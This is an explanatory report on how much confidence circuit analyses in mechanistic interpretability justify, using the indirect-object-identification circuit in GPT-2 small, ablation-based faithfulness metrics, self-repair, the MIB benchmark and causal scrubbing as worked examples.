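# How Much Confidence a Single Circuit Analysis Justifies, and What Would Prove Mechanistic Understanding

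## What a circuit analysis claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. Training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure that results. In a circuit analysis, researchers try to recover part of that procedure. They choose one behaviour of one network, identify the parts that produce it, and describe the algorithm those parts run. This report is about how much confidence a single such study justifies, and what would prove that the researchers have understood the network.

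One careful study can give good evidence that certain parts of a network affect a behaviour on the kind of input the researchers tested. It gives weaker evidence for their account of the algorithm, since a different algorithm could pass the same tests, and little reason to extend that account to untested inputs or other networks. The researchers' confidence adds little, because a wrong explanation that fits the results can convince them as much as a correct one. The closest thing to proof is a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance that is derived from the explanation and takes less computation to check than running the network on every input.

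### The network as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream and treats it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to.

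Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Some of its weights determine which tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently, and their outputs simply add up. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. If we ignore a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in essentially this form:

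$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Here h₀ is the vector for the original token, Attnₖ is the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLPₖ is the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Because each component adds a separate term, researchers can draw the network as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to any later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. An explanation makes a further claim about the circuit, which is that it runs a particular algorithm and each component plays a particular role in it. Two research groups could agree on every component in a circuit and still disagree about the explanation.

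### From parts to a tested description

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and check whether the description predicts the network's behaviour. If it doesn't, they revise the description or the decomposition.

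Researchers choose how to decompose the network. Attention heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the network's real working parts may not correspond to individual heads or neurons. The description is also only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions, and they list cases where different groups explained the same phenomenon differently.

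Most of the testing relies on two operations. In an ablation, researchers replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero, its average output, or its output on another input, and see how the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy a component's activation from one run into the other. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying a component's activation from the Italy prompt into the France prompt moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries some of the information that differs between the prompts. The experiment cannot detect components that carry information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

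### A worked example: who gets the drink?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-known circuit analyses. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56, and most of the experiments measure how much an intervention reduces it.

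The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute these steps to three main classes of attention head. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four other classes support or oppose this process, and the whole circuit has 26 heads.

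### Five claims, and what would refute each

An account like this contains several claims of very different strength, and it is easy to slip from a weaker claim to a stronger one. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to standards of evidence in the field, describes how this usually happens. Researchers get a list of heads from a patching experiment, name the heads after their apparent function, and a paragraph later write that the model "computes" the task with them. It helps to separate the claims and ask what observation would show each one to be false.

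The most modest claim is that certain components matter. Wang and colleagues tested this with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along chosen connections. They replaced what each head sent directly to the logits with its activity on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply for three late heads. The claim would have failed if the replacement had left the output unchanged, or had changed it no more than the same replacement did in comparable heads.

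An ablation that has no effect refutes the claim only if nothing else in the network has compensated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call Backup Name Mover Heads, compensated. Someone who had run only that experiment might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a positive result supports a statement about what the intervention does on the tested prompts, but does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism.

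The claim that a circuit's components suffice means that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues make a qualified version of this claim, that their 26 heads complete the bulk of the task. By their measure, the circuit retains 87% of the full network's performance. But in that test they ablated only the other attention heads and left the MLP layers running. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They therefore showed that the 26 heads suffice with the MLPs' help, but they did not work out what the MLPs contribute.

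A sufficient circuit is also not necessarily the only one, or the smallest. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that one working example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size suffices, but showing that no smaller circuit does requires ruling out every smaller circuit. That takes more work as the number of smaller circuits grows.

Assigning a role to a component takes different evidence from showing that it belongs to a circuit. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* points out that calling head 9.9 in the IOI circuit a "name mover" predicts what the head will do in other circumstances, which an ablation cannot confirm. Wang and colleagues also used the Name Movers' weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average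 head. If the heads had failed to copy the names they attended to, the label would have been wrong.

Other labels in the same circuit have less evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues checked the Duplicate Token Heads by looking at where they attend in random sequences of tokens, and acknowledge that they skipped a closer study of the weights for lack of time. The circuit also includes induction heads, which earlier work had found to continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again. In the IOI circuit, these heads seem instead to supply information about where the repeated name first appeared, so their label would mislead a reader who took it as a full description of what they do.

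An even stronger claim is that the components together run a particular algorithm. Correct answers cannot establish this, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. A network could solve every IOI sentence by suppressing the name that occurs twice, or by finding the giver in the last clause and suppressing that name. To tell the two apart, researchers have to alter an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm requires. If it doesn't, the proposed algorithm is wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) accordingly separates claims about a component's effect from claims that a simpler high-level model matches the network.

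Wang and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind on the step between detecting the repetition and suppressing the name. When they changed what the Duplicate Token and induction heads passed on about the *position* of the first "John", the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was under 8% of that drop. This suggests that these heads mostly pass on a location. "Discard the name that occurs twice" is a fair summary of the result, but the procedure is closer to "ignore whatever is at that position".

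The most ambitious claims are that the account holds on all inputs or that it holds in other networks. One class of inputs on which the network does something else would refute the first, and one network that solves the task differently would refute the second. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates. They also tested inputs just outside that range by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again, so that both names occurred twice. The model then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

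An account based on detecting duplicates predicts that the model will do worse on such sentences, and it did. Yet the algorithm as stated would discard both names and leave nothing to output, while the model still ranked the right name higher in about 77% of cases. The model must be using something beyond the three steps, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand these examples. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, they again found a small set of heads that directly affects the output, but some of those heads attend to neither name. They do not claim that the circuit is universal, but they hope that detailed studies of single cases will prove useful more widely, as studies of fruit flies have in biology.

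### When passing a test counts for much

One good score is not enough to support all five claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited papers in the field and found that authors repeatedly cite a measure such as faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour) to support a causal claim, without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. To guard against this, a checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) has separate items for evidence that the components are sufficient, evidence that they are necessary, performance on fresh data, and stability when researchers repeat the search with different random seeds. A toy IOI explanation passed on sufficiency and necessity but had no stability analysis.

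Even the right kind of test may provide little evidence. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a sceptic who reads a single claim such as "this head is an induction head" cannot tell whether the researcher has found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. The sceptic needs to know how likely the noise was to produce the same result.

Passing a test is strong evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably fail. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a test result if the explanation is right by its probability if the explanation is wrong. Suppose a correct explanation passes a test 90% of the time. If wrong explanations pass it 60% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and is only weak evidence. If they pass it 3% of the time, the ratio is 30.

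*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a realistic example in its discussion of how language models explain their own decisions. Researchers often find that a small set of components accounts for most of an effect, and infer that those components use the information under study. But some components matter to almost anything the network does, so ablating them would disturb the behaviour whether or not they handled that information. The remedy is to repeat the experiment on other components of the same kind, in the same layer and of similar general importance. If these recover just as much of the effect, the original finding was about as likely whether or not the inference is correct, and its likelihood ratio is close to one.

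## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the network

The usual way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues used this test and two stricter ones in their 2022 study of IOI. Much of the later work on scoring circuits either builds on their three criteria or disputes how researchers apply them.

### Three criteria and a small example

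Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over the test sentences. F(C) is the logit difference that remains after researchers ablate every component outside C. A backslash means "without", so M∖K is the network with the set of components K ablated.

A circuit is faithful if this quantity is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the circuit and the network also stay close when researchers remove the same components from both. For every subset K of C, this quantity, the incompleteness score, should be small:

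$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

And it is minimal if every component v matters in at least one condition. For each v there should be some set K of other circuit components that makes this quantity large:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

Suppose a network has only three heads. Heads A and B each find the right name on their own, and head D does nothing. The logit difference is 4.0 when A and B both run, 3.6 when only one of them runs, and 0 when neither does.

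A researcher who proposes A alone as the circuit will get a good faithfulness result, because A keeps 3.6 of the 4.0 logit difference, or 90%. But the proposed circuit leaves out B, which does the same job. The completeness test reveals this omission by removing A from both the circuit and the network. The circuit then has nothing left, so its logit difference is 0, while the network still has B and reaches 3.6. The incompleteness score is therefore 3.6, nearly the whole behaviour.

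A circuit of A and B and a circuit of A, B and D are both faithful and complete. Minimality rules out the second, because removing D changes nothing, whatever else we ablate. Removing A from the intact circuit lowers the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.6, which could look negligible, but once B is gone, removing A lowers it from 3.6 to 0. The definition therefore lets researchers choose K, the set of components to remove before testing each one.

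Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient by measuring what it can do with the rest of the network ablated. Minimality tests whether each component is necessary, but only in the weak sense that it matters in some condition, which may be artificial. Completeness also tests whether the whole circuit is necessary, because when K is the entire circuit, removing K must make the network lose the behaviour.

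### How the IOI circuit did in 2022

The 26-head IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the full network's logit difference of 3.56, which gives the 87% figure. Every head also passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a condition in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness was harder to test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Incompleteness scores were small when they removed random subsets or a whole class of heads at a time. They then ran a greedy search, which built up K one component at a time to make the gap between circuit and network as large as possible. The search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The match with the earlier 87% is a coincidence, and here a high percentage is a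 bad result. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not identify what the subsets had in common.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the Backup Name Mover Heads and a class of heads that make the correct name less likely. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the fuller circuit. Random and class-by-class removals showed that the smaller circuit was missing something, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. They concluded that their circuit improves on the simpler one but fails the most demanding tests.

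### The choices inside a score

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation, besides the metric. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two were run with all the same choices.

Researchers who remove a component must choose what replaces its output. Zero is the simplest value, but it is arbitrary, and it can push the network into a state it never normally enters because later components may depend on the usual average. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output, and resampled ablation substitutes its output on another input. Both remove only information that varies between inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the ablated heads still carried the information that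 a name should come next. Their circuit therefore explains how the network selects between the names, but not how it comes to output a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants to include that part.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate a node, which changes what every later component receives from it, or an edge, which changes what only one of them receives. If the circuit specifies that a head matters only at certain token positions, they can ablate at specific positions or at all of them.

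When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the IOI circuit, the score changed a lot. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Ablating edges at specific token positions, the setting that best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%, which means the right name's lead over the wrong one was larger in the circuit than in the full network. Resampled ablations gave lower scores than mean ablations, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the wrong name scored higher than the right one. Miller and colleagues suggest that with a different method Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit much less, or ended up with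 a different one.

The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 2/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence and then average, we get 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they divided first.

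The per-sentence scores also vary widely. A few reach tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full network's logit difference on those sentences is close to zero, but the spread is large in the middle of the distribution too. The circuit therefore matches the network only on average, at 87%, while overshooting on many sentences and undershooting on many others.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One completes variable names in Python documentation strings (the Docstring circuit), and it scored much better under edge ablation with mean values than with resampled ones. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole network on this task leaves accuracy at about 33%, the rate for guessing. Resampling the whole network leaves it at 0%, because the replacement values come from an athlete who plays a different sport and so push the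 network towards a wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where recall happens and did not claim to have the full circuit.

Miller and colleagues argue that often no single setting gives the true score. Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose true algorithm they knew. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Resampling leaves it intact, because the positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can omit the edge. Neither circuit is wrong, because they answer different questions, and a score means little unless the researchers say which question they asked.

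### Comparing a circuit with chance

Even with the method fixed, it is hard to know whether 87% is impressive. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. In each of the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data fail to refute that hypothesis.

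For equivalence, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to do better on a random input, meaning the circuit does better with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For independence, the null hypothesis is that the performance of what remains after ablating the circuit is statistically independent of the full network's performance. The minimality test is run on one edge at a time. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. The null hypothesis is that removing a real edge changes the score more than at least 90% of these dummy removals do. If this hypothesis is rejected for even one edge, the circuit fails the test.

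Two of the six circuits were hard-coded. For each, researchers had written a short program and compiled it into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained networks and include the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
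|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's | Hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Trained, 2 layers | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Trained, 4 layers | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Docstring result is unclear because the main text reports that the circuit passed the minimality test, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the dummy ones.

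The hard-coded circuits show that a real circuit can pass these tests. The discovered circuits' failures vary in seriousness. Failing equivalence is not very surprising. The IOI circuit outperformed the full network on 24% of inputs, and a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference on average should do worse than the full network on most inputs. Failing independence matters more, because it means something outside the circuit still carries information about the task. The minimality failures were also substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The passes also call for some caution, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

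They also ran an easier test of sufficiency. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time, and in this test a circuit passes if that hypothesis is rejected. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. The induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of theirs. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary collections of parts, but random circuits are easy to outperform. The smaller IOI circuit from 2022 was a much stronger alternative, and measuring faithfulness could not rule it out.

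To test whether each circuit was necessary, Shi and colleagues compared the damage from ablating it with the damage from ablating random parts of the same size. Ablating any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than ablating random parts from outside it. But on the two GPT-2 tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire network when the ablated values were resampled, though not when they were set to zero. Resampling every value makes the network give its answer to the prompt the values came from, which may score better than the output of a half-ablated network. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from ablation alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

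### Self-repair

Necessity tests have another problem, which Wang and colleagues encountered with the Backup Name Mover Heads. These heads mostly take on their role after the Name Mover Heads are ablated, whereas B in the three-head example had its role all along. One head that normally lowers the correct name's score raised it after the ablation.

This also happens outside the IOI task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated an attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer compensated by increasing its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on general training text, in models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair throughout, but it was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. On some prompts the network overcorrected.

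Part of the compensation requires no backup component. Before the network computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed.

An ablation measures a component's contribution minus whatever the rest of the network compensates for. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later components make up 1.8 when it is removed, the logit difference falls by only 0.2. *The Hydra Effect* concludes that automated searches that rank components by the total effect of ablating them do not fully reflect how the intact network works. Path patching can help because it can hold the other heads at their normal values.

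Self-repair also makes it harder to say what belongs in a circuit. A complete circuit must include the backup heads, because without them it behaves differently from the network after an ablation. But these heads contribute little when nothing is ablated. Wang and colleagues included eight of them, using a 2% effect cut-off that they describe as arbitrary, so the number of heads in their circuit depends on that choice.

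### Faithfulness as a benchmark

More recent work has tried to standardise the scoring. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that fixes the tasks, the replacement inputs and the metric, so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness against the network with everything ablated, which we can write as ∅:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

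Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer to the original input and the correct answer to the replacement input. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full network.

The ratio can go far outside that range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 and another with 0.07. A score of 3.48 is good if the aim is to find components that promote the behaviour, but bad if the aim is to reproduce what the network does. Mueller and colleagues say earlier work mixed these aims, so they score them separately. They compute f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. The area under the resulting curve measures how well a method finds helpful components. The area between the curve and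 1 measures how far its circuits depart from the network's behaviour, so lower is better.

On that second measure, random circuits scored 0.75 for IOI in GPT-2 small, while several methods got down to 0.02 or 0.03. School science questions were harder. On the more difficult set, the best method scored 0.18 with Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model. But the score barely reflects performance on very small circuits. Circuits with under a tenth of the edges take up only a tenth of the range, so a method could do badly on all of them and still get a low total.

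The results also support the warning from Miller and colleagues. One fast method scored 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small when it searched with resampled ablations and 0.29 when it searched with mean ablations. The benchmark tests circuits with resampled ablations, so Mueller and colleagues expected a search with the same kind of ablation to perform better.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check whether methods ranked the true edges above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Patching each edge individually, which gave the best faithfulness result for IOI in GPT-2 small, scored only 0.28. The two results come from different networks, and patching each edge is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many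 together. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method with good faithfulness scores has found the right edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

A high score is good evidence that the chosen parts produce the behaviour on these inputs under this kind of ablation. The evidence is stronger if the score stays high under other reasonable ablations and exceeds the scores of serious rival circuits. The score is not evidence about *why* those parts produce the behaviour, because the calculation never uses the explanation. If two researchers agree on the 26 IOI heads but disagree about the algorithm, their circuit scores 87% either way, so the likelihood ratio between their explanations is one. *Can Language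 Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks, including MIB, score how well a method locates a circuit, and that hardly anyone has benchmarked explanations of what the components do.

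## Testing the proposed algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit, as well as the circuit itself, by working out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then swapping them and checking whether the behaviour survives. For example, if an attention head only detects that a name has occurred before, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in any other such sentence. In the IOI circuit, this swap would probably disrupt the behaviour when the repeated name is in a different place, because the Duplicate Token Heads mostly pass on a position. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general procedure.

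### Causal scrubbing on a toy network

The researchers first write the explanation as a graph and map each node to a part of the network. In Redwood's toy example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. In the explanation, node A′ checks the first number, B′ checks the second, and D′ is true if either check succeeds. These nodes map to the network's components A, B and D. The network also has a component C that feeds into D. Leaving C out of the explanation amounts to claiming that C is irrelevant.

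This explanation permits two kinds of swap. The researchers may replace A's activation with the one from any input that gives A′ the same value. For example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so they are interchangeable at A. The researchers may also replace anything the explanation treats as irrelevant with its value on any other input.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible in one run, working backwards from the output. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".

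1. Only the value of D′ should matter to the answer. The researchers pick a random input for which D′ is also true, say (8, 0, 4), and set out to compute D for that input instead.
2. On (8, 0, 4), A′ is true and B′ is false. For A, they pick a random input whose first number is above 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, they pick one whose second number is not, say (7, 2, 5).
3. A should use only the first number, so they give it the 4 and take its other two numbers from a random input. They give B the 2 and fill in its other numbers the same way.
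4. They take C's activation from another random input.

D now combines activations from several unrelated inputs, but it will still output "true" if the explanation is right. If the researchers had left out B and claimed that the network checks only the first number, they would have drawn B's activation at random. The network would then have given wrong answers whenever the random second number fell on the wrong side of 3.

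The researchers repeat this for many inputs and calculate the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. They usually report the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The scale works like MIB's faithfulness score, except that the baseline is the loss after the researchers break the connection they want to explain.

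Redwood Research prefers resampled values to zeros or averages because it is testing whether a component carries relevant information, not whether the network could work without that component.

### Induction heads

In one of its two applications, Redwood tested the standard account of induction heads in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* illustrates the account with a passage that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley", so it should predict "ley" next.

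An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. It attends where the two match and copies a value from there. In the standard account, a "previous-token head" in the first layer marks "ley" as a token that came after "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head's query matches that mark, and the head copies "ley". The query and the value should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key only on the previous-token head.

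On tokens after which induction tends to help, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the output of the model's two induction heads with their output on other text. Each explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers. Tested separately, the claim about values scored 90%, the one about keys 79% and the one about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims scored 35%.

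They then revised the explanation five times:

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Add what all first-layer heads contribute through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Let the head match on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Stop scrubbing the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads | 91% |
| Scrub them again, but treat the three other heads as always attending to the current token | 86% |
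| Separate typical from atypical contexts for the previous-token head | 89% |

The researchers made most of the revisions after looking at what the previous version had scrubbed away. For example, they found that three first-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the current token. A first-layer head sees only the tokens themselves, so attending to an earlier "urs" gives the same output as attending to the current one. The researchers could therefore describe these heads as if they always attended to the current token.

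That revision lowered the score from 91% to 86%, but the researchers still considered it an improvement because the 91% version specified too little about what the heads do. An explanation that permits no swaps would score 100% without explaining anything. We therefore have to judge a score together with how much the explanation specifies.

### Balanced parentheses

The other application was to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. Redwood's researchers had already studied this network by hand. They believed it checks whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal, and whether the nesting depth ever falls below zero. In their account, two heads pass the result of the first check to the output, and a third head passes the result of the second.

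This explanation recovered 88% of the loss. But the two counting heads also treated strings that start with a closing parenthesis as unbalanced, even when the counts were equal. When the researchers added this to the explanation, it recovered 93%. They noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing.

Redwood Research reports that the score fell when they tried to explain how the heads get their information. It was 88% with an account of the counting heads' inputs, 84% with an account of the nesting head's inputs, and 72% with both. The last version combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, so small errors in the explanation have many chances to lower the score.

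Even the 72% score overstates how good the explanation is. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of only about 0.57. The score is high because its baseline, which pairs the network's very confident answers with shuffled labels, has a loss of 4.30. The researchers replied that the scrubbed network is overconfident, and that they would expect a simple rescaling of its outputs to do much better than the constant guess. The induction scores use a different baseline, so we can't compare them with these.

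A few months later, one of the method's authors wrote in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing* that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. Explanations with lower scores were partly correct, and nobody had a good way to judge how much a partly correct explanation is worth.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the named authors, later described the work's main contribution as negative results. He said that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and that the method gave only mediocre results for IOI. He thinks few people adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he attributes to the explanations being unimpressive. Another commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on very small models. Researchers who train networks with mostly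 zero weights to make circuits simpler say that their own tests fall short of causal scrubbing.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions can also make swaps that should change the answer, and researchers then check whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm requires.

They choose a base input b and a source input s. In the algorithm, they run b but set one variable V to the value it has on s. In the network, they run b but copy in the activation from s at the location L that supposedly represents V. The two outputs should agree:

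$$\mathrm{Network}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = \mathrm{Algorithm}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

In the toy example, suppose the base input is (1, 2, 7), for which the answer is "false", and the source input is (8, 0, 4). A′ is true on the source, so setting A′ to that value in the base run changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If the network still answers "false" after the researchers copy in A's activation from the source, A does not play the role they gave it. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap at A, because A′ has different values on the two inputs.

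If the outputs agree for every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer this relation as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability because it defines when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a complicated network. In practice, researchers test a sample of base and source inputs and report the share on which the outputs agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to work from 2020 on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers later used interventions to challenge a published explanation of networks that multiply permutations.

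Interchange interventions can refute explanations that predict the wrong change, but a reply in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing* warns that swaps meant to change the answer can put the network in a state it never normally enters. An explanation that is correct for ordinary inputs might then fail the test. Causal scrubbing is less prone to this problem but can still run into it, because it also mixes activations that would never occur together. It has the advantage of applying all the permitted swaps at once and giving a single number for the whole explanation.

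### How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, and errors can cancel in an average. Suppose the network's loss is 0.2 on one input and 0.6 on another, and scrubbing reverses them. The average is still 0.4, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss although the scrubbed network behaves differently on both inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial examples with known answers. Causal scrubbing identified correct explanations but also passed some wrong ones, mainly because of this kind of cancellation. Comparing the losses input by input would reveal the cancellation. Redwood's researchers preferred the average because some of a network's behaviour is noise, and matching every output would require them to explain the noise too.

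An explanation can also score higher because it leaves something out. Some heads in the IOI circuit lower the logit of the correct name. If an explanation omits them, causal scrubbing replaces their outputs with outputs from random sentences, so they no longer lower that name's logit in particular. The gain can hide a loss caused by something else the explanation missed.

In the parentheses network, a more specific explanation of the nesting head scored higher than a less specific one, 84% against 77%, although adding detail should normally lower the score. The head reads information from every position in the string, and one sign of imbalance anywhere can be enough to change the answer. The more specific version assembled the information at each position from several different strings, which diluted stray signs of imbalance that the explanation had not accounted for. The researchers concluded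 that the higher score was not legitimate. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever that would change the score most, so that an omission can't go unnoticed because it raises the score.

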